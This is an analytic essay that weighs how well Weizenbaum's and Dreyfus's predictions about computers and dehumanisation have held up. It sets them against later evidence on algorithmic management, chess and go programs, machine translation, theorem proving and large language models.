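Weizenbaum thought computers would change people's idea of what a person is, and in his 1972 article he suggested that this might prove to be their most important effect. He compared the computer with the microscope. Before the microscope was invented, he wrote, people commonly understood disease as a punishment from God. The discovery of tiny living organisms led to the germ theory of disease, helped prepare the way for Darwin, and so changed how people saw themselves. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen this, but by 1972 academics, industrialists and journalists were already discussing whether the computer would show that the brain is "merely a meat machine".

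### How the idea was supposed to spread

Weizenbaum credited the phrase to a colleague, usually taken to be Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He found a more respectable version in the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In 1969 Simon wrote that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that his behaviour looks complicated largely because his surroundings are. He gave the example of an ant on a beach, whose winding path reflects the bumps in the sand more than anything in the ant. Weizenbaum asked "How does one insult a machine?" and objected that Simon's view leaves no room for an individual with "deeply internalized values".

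Weizenbaum expected the idea that people are machines to spread through a mistake about what programs prove. A program can reproduce behaviour without explaining it, but once a computer understands even a little ordinary language, people are tempted to think it has captured something essential about them. Colby had published a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and Weizenbaum thought nobody could learn anything about paranoia from the imitation alone. Most people could not judge claims about such programs for themselves and had to rely on computer scientists and the press. He wrote that it was no wonder that those who worked with large military systems every day "begin to believe that men are merely machines", but he gave no evidence that they did.

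Weizenbaum thought the metaphor of computation could enlarge people's view of the world if they kept it as one perspective among several. He thought the danger came from "lazy minds" who used it to explain everything.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book dealt more with how people would be treated. In it he called a person dehumanised whenever others treat him as less than a whole person. He used surgeons as an example in his reply to McCarthy. He wrote that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient, and that after years of this many surgeons come to see everyone, "most importantly themselves", as objects. In this example, treating people as objects leads to the belief that they are objects, while in 1972 he had mostly argued that a belief about machines would spread and do the damage. If the surgeons are the better guide, this belief is more likely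 to appear in people whose work makes them handle others as cases, whatever they think about computers.

Dreyfus gave his version of the warning in the last sentence of the last chapter of Part III of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972 first edition, p. 192). The risk, he wrote, is "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings".

Dreyfus argued that human needs are never completely fixed in advance. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before he met her, and he then sees his earlier life as having lacked her. A computer, by contrast, works from goals that someone has already specified. Dreyfus also thought that when people turn their deepest concerns into objects to study and choose among, those concerns "no longer have a grip on us". Whole cultures can change what they care about too. In his example, people under Christianity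 came to distrust heroism as a sign of pride and to find goodness in the sacrifices of saints. So if people began to think of themselves as digital devices, they might gradually come to live like them, even if they got no worse at puzzles.

That forecast is hard to refute because it contains both an "if" and a "may". Dreyfus blamed two thousand years of philosophy more than he blamed the computer. His introduction quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning".

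### What their opponents said

The most forceful reply at the time was McCarthy's *An Unreasonable Book*, a review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. McCarthy was most alarmed by the suggestion that some research was "obscene" because of the picture of humanity behind it. He thought the word was so vague that officials or activists could use it to stop work they disliked. He also argued that moral philosophy had never found a plausible way to relate human beliefs to the physical world. If he was right, the computer model of people was not replacing a better one.

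In his response to the review, Weizenbaum wrote that he mainly meant that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from science, religion or politics. McCarthy (1976) then argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions and not in rationality. By the same argument, a manager who treats workers as interchangeable parts has a bad theory of workers, which better science might correct.

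McCarthy made a good case for letting the research continue, but he did not refute the prediction that people would come to see themselves as machines. Legitimate research can change how people see themselves, as Darwin's did.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate who had helped create Dendral, addressed the warning in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, which *The New York Times* had commissioned. He asked whether success in building intelligent machines would justify treating people as mere machines. He replied that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special life force and simply thought their own people had more of it. People who study life as a mechanism, he argued, are too impressed by its complexity to start holy wars.

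Lederberg was right that people can be brutal without believing that humans are machines. But he went too far in suggesting that a scientific outlook protects against brutality. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American biologists and doctors supported laws under which states sterilised some 60,000 people they judged unfit to have children.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had also worked on Dendral, pointed out in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Showing that an organisation has become more impersonal would therefore not be enough to prove Weizenbaum right.

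### What would count as a miss

Weizenbaum's warning combines three claims, about what people believe, how they regard each other and how organisations treat them. The first would be wrong if people who use computers every day still mostly thought of human beings as more than machines. The second would be wrong if contact with humanlike AI left people's opinion of others unchanged, or raised it. The third would be wrong if employers who manage staff by software treated them no worse than other employers do, or treated them worse for reasons unrelated to beliefs about the mind.

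### Whether people think of themselves as machines

People often describe minds in machine terms, saying that they need to process bad news or that a habit is hard-wired. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender, Gebru and colleagues had introduced the term in 2021 for language models, which in their view string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Altman was probably half joking, but this is the step Weizenbaum described, in which someone who builds the machines applies a description of them to everybody.

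Figures of speech are weak evidence of what people believe, though. People also talk about "letting off steam" and "blowing a fuse", and hardly any of them think they are boilers or electrical circuits.

Surveys of belief suggest otherwise. In the Pew Research Center's large 2023–24 survey of religion in the United States, 86 per cent of adults said that people have a soul or spirit as well as a physical body. Americans are more religious than people in most other rich countries, and someone can believe in a soul and also think that the brain works like a computer. But after forty years of personal computers, most Americans evidently do not think that people are *merely* machines.

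People also use comparisons to machines as insults. ChatGPT users who disliked GPT-5 called it "robotic", and people say the same of a dull speaker. Since about 2018, people online have mocked those they consider unthinking as "NPCs", short for non-player characters, the computer-controlled figures in a video game. This insult does use a computing metaphor to belittle others, but it works only because the speaker assumes that a proper human being is different.

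Weizenbaum's warning held up better among specialists. The chapter "Thinking of Yourself as a Machine" in Turkle's *The Second Self* describes people around artificial intelligence research who understood their own minds as collections of programs. Much of academic psychology also came to treat thinking as information processing, though a researcher can use that as a working assumption without believing it covers everything about a person.

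Weizenbaum was wrong about one detail of how the idea would spread. In 1972 he wrote that acquiring the computing metaphor seemed to require experience of writing programs. He feared that people who had the metaphor and people who did not might become unable to communicate with each other. But people picked up the vocabulary of computing without learning to program, much as they had picked up Freud's without reading him.

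### Whether humanlike AI makes people seem less human

The most direct evidence for Weizenbaum's warning comes from the consumer researchers Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, they describe five experiments on robots and digital assistants that seem to have social and emotional abilities. Participants who encountered these machines credited them with a more humanlike mind than other participants credited to machines without those abilities. They then rated other people as less human, and were more willing to treat people badly or to accept such treatment.

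Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. When a machine seems to have feelings, people begin to group it with human beings, and they come to judge human beings more as they judge machines. Weizenbaum feared something similar, but he expected the damage to come from programs that seemed to think, rather than from machines that seemed to feel, as it did in these experiments.

A lower rating does not always mean a lower opinion. Someone might rate people's capacity for emotion at 95 out of 100 with a toaster in mind, and at 85 after watching an expressive robot, only because she now has to fit the robot on the same scale. The questions about treatment are better evidence because the answers depend less on how a person uses the scale. But brief encounters in an experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, and other researchers would need to repeat the result before it could count as strong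 evidence.

The month-long trials of companion and warm chatbots found no overall harm to people's relationships or social health. But they are only indirect evidence against Kim and McGill, because they measured things like loneliness and contact with friends, and someone could see friends as often as before while caring less about strangers.

### When people value feeling more

People may also respond to capable machines by deciding that whatever machines lack is what matters most. Turkle saw children do this in her early studies. When computers seemed clever, the children stopped treating cleverness as what makes someone a person and talked about love and feelings instead.

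Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), using a list of 20 human attributes. People thought machines shared some of these, such as using logic, while others seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or feeling love. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, and others read one about trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human.

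People can change what they call essential without treating anyone differently. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, came closer to testing how people treat each other. In six studies with 3,312 participants, they found that reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice against other races and religions. In one study, participants set wages in an economic simulation, and those who had robots in mind paid members of their own group and of other groups more equally. The researchers attribute this to robots making the differences between human beings look small.

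In experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), people similarly valued pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made, and thought human artists were more creative when they could compare human art with AI art.

These findings are the opposite of Kim and McGill's, perhaps because people encountered the machines differently. An article about AI's progress, or a reminder that robots are taking jobs, presents machines as rivals, so people look for what sets human beings apart. A robot that appears to have feelings seems more like a fellow creature. If this explanation is right, the comforting results may not last. The children Turkle studied could accept that machines were logical and still see love as uniquely human, but that division is harder to maintain when a chatbot writes tenderly to its user.

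The evidence that people value the body more is weaker. Dreyfus thought having a body was what separated people from computers, but Santoro and Monin's participants placed sensing temperature among the things machines can also do. They saw feeling and character as distinctively human.

### Management by algorithm

Many employers now use software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. It found that 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that draws up a weekly rota, which few people would call degrading.

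Some uses are much harsher. In a letter that *The Verge* published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon told a US labour agency that a system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in little more than a year. The company said supervisors could override the system. If they seldom did, workers were losing their jobs largely because of a productivity figure, which is a fair example of treating someone as less than a whole person.

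Employers treated workers as machines long before they had computers. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed workers with a stopwatch and prescribed their movements, wrote that "in the future the system must be first". Software has made Taylor's methods cheaper and allowed employers to apply them all day. Employers usually wanted more work for the same wages, a motive that doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

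Workers do not always mind taking instructions from a machine. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments and one with 1,654 people in a large organisation. Participants thought a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did, because they felt the algorithm reduced them to numbers and ignored their circumstances. But in a field experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bai, Dai and colleagues found that workers thought it fairer to get their list of items from a machine than from a person, and worked faster too. People may dislike being judged by a formula and still welcome one that stops a supervisor from giving friends the easy jobs. Buchanan's example of voting depends on the same advantage.

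The study closest to Weizenbaum's concern is *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (2024), by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues. They found that people managed by an algorithm were less inclined to help their colleagues, and more inclined to see others as objects, than people with a human manager. Like Weizenbaum's surgeons, they seem to have picked up the attitude from how the work was organised, since nobody had told them that the brain was a machine.

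### The verdict

| Claim | Score so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| People come to believe they are machines | Mostly wrong about the public, partly right about specialists | Asking the same people the same questions about the mind for years, and recording how much they use AI |
| Humanlike AI lowers people's regard for each other | Cannot be scored yet, because short experiments point both ways | A trial lasting months that assigns people to emotional or plain chatbots, or to none, and observes how they treat others |
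| Organisations treat people worse as a result | Harsh treatment is real, but its link to this belief is unproven | Measuring managers' views of their staff before and after some workplaces adopt the software, and comparing them with workplaces that have not |
| People become more like machines | Cannot be scored | An agreed measure of what "like a machine" means, and a group of people who do think of themselves that way |

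The condition in Dreyfus's forecast, shown in the last row, remains unmet because most people have not come to think of themselves as digital devices. The pupils who did worse in mathematics after practising with a chatbot should not be counted as his "subintelligent human beings", since they had missed out on practice and nothing suggests that they had started to think of themselves in that way.

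Weizenbaum's point about surgeons has so far held up better than his argument about the meat machine. There is little evidence that people absorb a theory of the mind from computers and then mistreat each other because of it. There is somewhat better evidence that people who work under an impersonal system begin to treat their colleagues impersonally, and this can happen even to people who are sure that human beings have souls.

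## Dreyfus's predictions of what computers could not do

Dreyfus was sure that machines could not become like people, though he feared that people would become more like machines. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that a machine able to use ordinary language "would have to have a body" and be at home in the human world, which no digital computer was. If he was right, a chatbot can't be a real partner in conversation, and everyone who confides in one or takes its advice is making the same mistake as ELIZA's users. If he was wrong, much of today's attachment and deference to chatbots can be explained more simply by the quality of their answers.

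### The problem of relevance

Dreyfus's argument starts from how people work out what matters in a situation. In one of his examples, a knife at home usually has to do with eating, in a hospital with surgery and in a fight with wounding someone, so a computer that reads a sentence about a knife needs to know the setting. Its programmer could write a rule for recognising a home, perhaps by listing tables, plates and beds. But a department store has all of these too, so the computer needs to know the wider setting before it can apply the rule. Any rule for recognising that wider setting would depend on a still wider one, and so on without end.

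Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are always in some situation. They carry their sense of that situation from one moment to the next, and their bodies and needs structure it in ways that other people share. To give a computer the same starting point, a programmer would have to write down everything that people take for granted.

He also discussed an example that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had published in 1960. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could tell that this was a playpen and not a writing pen. Marvin Minsky proposed giving the program some facts about the sizes of things. Dreyfus replied that facts would not be enough, because the same sentence whispered in a James Bond film might well refer to a tiny box inside a writing pen.

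Weizenbaum seemed to Dreyfus to be the only artificial intelligence researcher who saw the problem. Weizenbaum had proposed arranging contexts in a tree, from the broadest down to the narrowest. Dreyfus objected that the program would still have to recognise which branch it was on. Weizenbaum was more hopeful than Dreyfus at the time, since he expected a program with a fairly broad context to be useful in practice.

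### Four kinds of activity

On page 204 of the 1972 book, Dreyfus turned the argument into predictions in a table that sorts intelligent activities by how much they depend on the situation. A summary of the table follows.

| Activity | What depends on the situation | Examples | Programs he thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Nothing, because meaning is irrelevant | Word-by-word translation, getting through a maze by trial and error | Lists and lookup tables |
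| Simple formal | Nothing, because every meaning is explicit | Nim, noughts and crosses, reading a typed page, theorems with a mechanical method of proof | Procedures that always work |
| Complex formal | Nothing outside the problem, but a lot within it | Chess, go, theorems with no mechanical method of proof, complex patterns in noise | Searches guided by rules of thumb |
| Nonformal | Everything | Riddles, translating and understanding ordinary language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

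Dreyfus called the complex formal activities only partially programmable and the nonformal ones "totally intractable". An earlier version of the table appears in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In it, he compared the field's researchers to alchemists, whose early success in extracting mercury encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold.

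The last row is unusually easy to score because it contains the word "None". It would be wrong if a digital computer did these things about as well as an ordinary competent person. The row above would be wrong if computers overtook the best human players and mathematicians.

### Chess and go

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus reported that a chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. He did not predict that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, though people often say he did. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces how later writers turned his report of one game into that prediction. By 1997 *Newsweek* was telling readers that he had "bluntly asserted" it.

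Dreyfus was partly responsible for the confusion. He had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and in 1967 he lost to MacHack, a new MIT program. When a computing newsletter printed the game beside his remark, he protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965. On television in 1997, he said he had always accepted that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find support for this in the 1965 paper, which says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But the paper also lists chess and go as "uncomputable" games, so he clearly expected computers to struggle with them in practice.

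Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning about chess as a process of elimination. A computer could try to follow every possible line of play, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that chess has at least 10^120 possible games. Some games have a mathematical shortcut. In nim, players take matches from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins, so a player can write the heap sizes in binary and look for a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. Nobody knew of such a shortcut for chess. The remaining option was to examine only the promising moves, using rules of thumb from good players. Dreyfus expected this approach to stall because experts see which moves are promising without following rules they could state.

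In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched enormous numbers of positions and also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters, favouring moves that had worked for them in the same position. It could therefore use the experts' skill without anybody having to put it into words. Martin and Williams call this an alternative that Dreyfus neglected, and they see ChatGPT, which learns from human writing, as a later example of it.

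Computers turned out not to need human games to learn chess. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules and let it play against itself, and within hours it was beating the strongest conventional program. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best go players in the world, by four games to one.

Dreyfus had nevertheless identified what the early programs lacked. In 1972 he wrote that a chess program needed something like a master's sense of which areas of the board were promising or threatening. Go programs that relied on hand-written rules of thumb remained weak for decades, whereas AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was ahead. Dreyfus was wrong to doubt that a digital computer could supply this kind of judgement.

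### Proving theorems

In 1972 Dreyfus counted the failure "to prove any interesting theorems" among the signs that artificial intelligence was in trouble. He was more impressed by SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics), a program that had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A mathematician chose its starting formulas and intervened whenever it began producing trivial results. Dreyfus saw this as the right division of labour, with the person judging what was relevant and the machine doing the laborious work.

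This arrangement lasted a long time. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, their computer checked a long list of cases according to a plan they had made. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP did more of the work itself when it proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reported that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

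Alpöge guided the approach, so a defender of Dreyfus could call this SAM on a larger scale. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If so, Claude supplied some of the judgement that Dreyfus had reserved for the mathematician, about which steps were worth taking. Judgements about AI's limits can go out of date quickly. Martin and Williams, who had been setting ChatGPT logic exercises since its release, wrote in 2025 that deduction did not seem to be "its strongest suit".

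### Translation, distorted patterns and conversation

Dreyfus wrote that no program could translate a natural language. The evidence supported him at the time, but programs now do it well enough for everyday purposes. Five American government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful. Fifty years later, Google said that more than 500 million people were using its translation service. Software still makes mistakes, especially in literature and in languages with little written text for it to learn from.

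Websites unintentionally ran a huge test of Dreyfus's prediction that computers could not recognise distorted patterns. From about 2000, many asked visitors to read warped letters, assuming that people could do this and programs could not. In 2014 Google reported that its software read the hardest of these puzzles correctly 99.8 per cent of the time. Machines do not recognise things in quite the way people do. Researchers can alter a photograph of a bus so slightly that nobody notices, and a network that had labelled it correctly will then label it an ostrich. But Dreyfus's prediction was about whether a program could do the task at all.

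The Winograd Schema Challenge is a modern successor to Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. The computer scientist Hector Levesque and his colleagues designed its sentences to require common sense. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the computer must work out what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues report that language models were getting more than 90 per cent right by 2019. They caution that success on the test turned out to need less common sense than its designers had hoped.

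Conversation is the hardest of these to score, because people disagree about what counts. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and they picked ELIZA 23 per cent of the time.

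*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes disagreement over such results. Some people think LLMs have passed Turing's test and so show signs of thinking, others think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. Dreyfus can't easily reject the test, though. He noted that philosophers might doubt whether behaviour proves intelligence, but he called the test "just what was needed" as a criterion for critics judging artificial intelligence. Five minutes with a stranger is an easy test, but people now talk with chatbots for hours about subjects they know well, as Richard Dawkins did with Claude.

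### How computers got round the regress

Dreyfus noticed that people work out the meaning of words and the situation at the same time, using each to understand the other. He thought a computer would have to do this in separate steps, so it would need to determine the context before it could interpret anything.

An LLM does break the process into separate operations, but each one resolves very little of the meaning. Every word starts as a list of numbers, and the network adjusts each list based on the words before it, repeating this through dozens of layers. After "surgeon", the numbers for "knife" shift towards its medical sense, and together the two words make "theatre", later in the sentence, more likely to mean an operating theatre. The program needs no rule for recognising a hospital. The computer still follows fixed rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and the model's information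 about knives comes from the text it was trained on.

Dreyfus was probably right that nobody could write down everything that makes a fact relevant. The best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering everyday facts and rules by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it still could not handle ordinary text nearly as well as an LLM can. But Dreyfus wrongly concluded that if nobody could state the rules, no digital computer could pick out what was relevant.

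In a 1968 memo preserved by Daily Papert, Seymour Papert complained that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus took the problem to be unsolvable. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a machine could not bet on horses as well as an intelligent person. Some overlooked fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, could always decide the race, and a machine could not check every such fact. Papert answered that people overlook things too, so Dreyfus was comparing the machine with a superhuman gambler.

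Papert's best objection was about size. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the early years, and his theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better. An IBM 7094, the machine that ran ELIZA, could do about 250,000 additions a second, while a single modern AI chip does about 10^15 simple calculations. The increase is:

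10^15 ÷ 250,000 = 4 billion times.

Papert also thought the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people. This view looks perceptive now that companies spend many billions of dollars on AI.

But Papert was wrong about which approach would work. He mocked "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that organised themselves or that nobody could understand. He thought intelligence would come from a large body of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. In 1969 he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on simple neural networks and discouraged others from working on them. LLMs have far more in common with the machines he mocked than with Cyc, which was closer to the approach he favoured.

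### Whether his hedges rescue him

Dreyfus added several qualifications that his critics tend to leave out. The broadest is in his claim that the human way of being in a situation is unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques". The wording is odd, since a new technique cannot make possible something that is impossible in principle. If he meant only the techniques of 1972, his claim was much more modest than the title of his book suggests. Even this narrower claim is only partly defensible, because neural networks were already conceivable. Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated one in 1958 that learned from examples, though nobody yet had a good way to train networks with many layers.

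Dreyfus also asked whether programmers could make computers "behave like children and bootstrap their way to intelligence", and answered that psychologists and programmers did not yet know enough to say. This is his best hedge, because today's systems do learn, and he said he was arguing only against programming a computer with a finished adult intelligence. But he suspected that learning would need the same human abilities as adult thought, and LLMs do not learn as children do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, which had no needs and no body to satisfy them with, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, more than 100,000 times as many words as a child meets by the age of thirteen.

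Dreyfus's remarks about nondigital machines weaken his position further. In 1965 he said that machines able to do nonformal tasks "could not be digital computers", and he later wrote that researchers should hope for human abilities only "in the long run of nondigital automata". LLMs, which run on digital chips, have since done what these statements ruled out. In a note to the 1972 book, he conceded that a digital computer might reproduce human behaviour indirectly, by simulating the brain's physical workings. But LLMs do not simulate a brain, though work on nerve cells inspired some of the early ideas behind them.

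Dreyfus later became more sympathetic to neural networks. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart argued that researchers had abandoned them too soon, and that a network might act skilfully without any theory of the world, much as people do. They still expected networks to have trouble telling which similarities matter. They illustrated this with a story about a network the army had trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It had supposedly learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on the same day.

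Nobody has found a record of that experiment, but networks do make this kind of mistake. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the image. The brothers concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Their warning about false similarities was good, but that conclusion has held up poorly, since LLMs usually respond to what a user means without having any of those things.

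Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think the human world "should be accessible by any other means" than human abilities and needs. LLMs have since gained a grasp of that world by another means, a very large amount of writing. That grasp still comes from people with bodies, who wrote the text, and this may explain why LLMs work.

### Suchman's defence

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, still defends a version of Dreyfus's position. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she described people trying to follow the automated instructions on a photocopier. The copier could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, so when they misunderstood a step, it often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

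Suchman (2026) argues in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, citing Dreyfus in support, that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technology. She says that people in conversation build an understanding together as they deal with whatever comes up in the world they share, and that no translation into digital input can capture this ability. She says she does not mean to belittle what computers can do.

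A chatbot is much better than the copier at recovering from a misunderstanding, because a user can tell it what went wrong. It still receives only what the user types, says or shows it, so it may miss something that anyone in the room would notice. But two people who know each other only through letters are also limited to what they write, and nobody doubts that they can converse. Suchman could reply that each letter writer, unlike the chatbot, has lived in the world. That difference is real, but it concerns the participants' history, so no improvement in the conversation could be evidence against her view.

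Her claim would be easier to test if she named a kind of misunderstanding that people can clear up together but chatbots cannot. Researchers could then see whether better models were getting closer to doing so. She may be right about the difference, but that would not make Dreyfus's table correct, because the table was about what programs could do.

### Simon's forecasts and Weizenbaum's

Dreyfus's record of predictions looks much better when compared with that of the people he was criticising. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

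| Simon's forecast for 1967 | By the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | No | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | Yes for the proof, by EQP in 1996 and with Claude in 2026, though people had posed both questions |
| A computer will write music that critics value | No | Unclear, because it depends on which critics |
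| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about them | No | No, though such models are common in some areas |

Dreyfus suggested that researchers meet in November 1967 to compare these predictions with the results, and wrote in 1972 that the anniversary had gone unnoticed. He also showed that some claims of success were exaggerated. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for finding what he believed was a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, missed by the greatest mathematicians for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof around the year 300.

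Dreyfus's predictions were a far better basis for planning for the 1970s than Simon's. But Simon also said that machines would eventually handle the same range of problems as the human mind, which now looks closer to the truth than Dreyfus's "None".

Unlike Dreyfus, Weizenbaum evidently expected too much of computers in his technical forecasts of 1972. A few specialists, such as the geologists who used LUNAR, could question a computer in English by 1980, as he had suggested, but most physicians could not. In the 1970s some doctors helped to test MYCIN, a Stanford program that asked typed questions about a patient's infection, but hospitals never adopted it for routine use. Weizenbaum also suggested that speech recognition would serve mainly for spying. He misjudged what people would want from it but did not doubt that it would work.

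### The verdict

Dreyfus was widely wrong about what digital computers could do. They now beat the best players of chess and go, and they do the translation, pattern recognition and conversation that his table listed as impossible to program. He was right that the methods of his time would not achieve this, and his explanation for their failure still holds up, since hand-written rules never captured what people find relevant.

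Dreyfus's claim that computers would need bodies has held up worst, because he applied it to language as well as physical skills, and machines learned to use language well without bodies. The claim was more plausible for physical skills. In the 1960s he doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and DeepMind did not report a robot that could win nearly half its matches against human players of mixed ability until 2024.

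## Which kinds of argument predicted well

Dreyfus argued from what machines are, while Weizenbaum often argued from what he had watched people do. The critics' arguments were mostly of four kinds:

- *Observed behaviour.* The critic extends what people already do with an existing machine.
- *Institutions.* The critic starts from how organisations assign work, blame and incentives.
- *Limits in principle.* The critic holds that machines cannot do something because of what machines or minds are.
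- *Culture.* The critic predicts how a technology will change people's picture of themselves.

The table sorts the eight cases by these kinds. Two of the cases contained separate claims, so they have two rows each.

| Claim | Kind of argument | Did it come true? | How widely? | For the reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People become emotionally involved with programs (Weizenbaum, 1976) | Observed behaviour | Yes | Roughly a million ChatGPT users a week, well under 1% | Partly. The programs contributed more than he thought |
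| Brief contact makes normal people think delusionally (Weizenbaum, 1976) | Observed behaviour | Yes, if he meant crediting a program with a mind | From a fifth to over half of people, depending on the question | Mostly not. Long use of complex programs fits better |
| A machine therapist would not cure patients (Weizenbaum, 1976) | Limits in principle | Probably not, for symptoms of depression | Trials found small average benefits | Doubtful |
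| Machine company replaces human company (Turkle, 2011) | Observed behaviour | Yes, to a small extent | Unknown among users of companion apps | Partly. Convenience matters too |
| People accept a machine's wrong answers (Weizenbaum, 1972) | Institutions | Yes | Common in experiments, unmeasured in most workplaces | Partly |
| Nobody answers for a machine's decisions (Weizenbaum, 1972) | Institutions | Mostly no | Courts usually found someone, though individuals often escaped | No |
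| Relying on machines costs people their skills (the Dreyfus brothers, 1980s) | A theory of learning, outside the four kinds | Yes for learners, unproven for experts | Seen in several randomised trials | About half |
| Nobody can abandon a large computer system (Weizenbaum, 1972) | Institutions | Sometimes | Some agencies are stuck, others have replaced or repaired theirs | Partly |
| People come to see themselves as machines (Weizenbaum, 1972) | Culture | Mostly no | Some specialists | Unproven |
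| Computers cannot use ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns (Dreyfus, 1972) | Limits in principle | No | Computers now do almost everything he ruled out | No, though he was right about why early programs failed |

Wiener's warning of 1960 has no row because its wording makes it almost impossible to prove wrong.

### Comparing the kinds

Arguments from observed behaviour have the best record, since all three claims came true at least in part. But Weizenbaum drew two of the three from the same people using the same program, so those two are hardly independent. The claims were also fairly safe. For example, people who confide in a crude program are likely to confide in a better one. In all three cases the critic was partly wrong about the cause, perhaps because watching people shows what they do more reliably than why they do it.

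Arguments based on how institutions behave have a mixed record. Weizenbaum described real pressures, such as programmers leaving before anyone else understood their work. He gave less weight to opposing forces, including courts, and managers willing to pay for repairs. Colby made the same kind of forecast when he expected therapists to run the computer systems that treated their patients, and he was wrong.

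Dreyfus's and Weizenbaum's claims about what computers cannot do in principle both failed, but the failure of Weizenbaum's claim, which was about therapy, is less certain. Most of the evidence that this kind of argument predicts poorly therefore comes from Dreyfus's claim.

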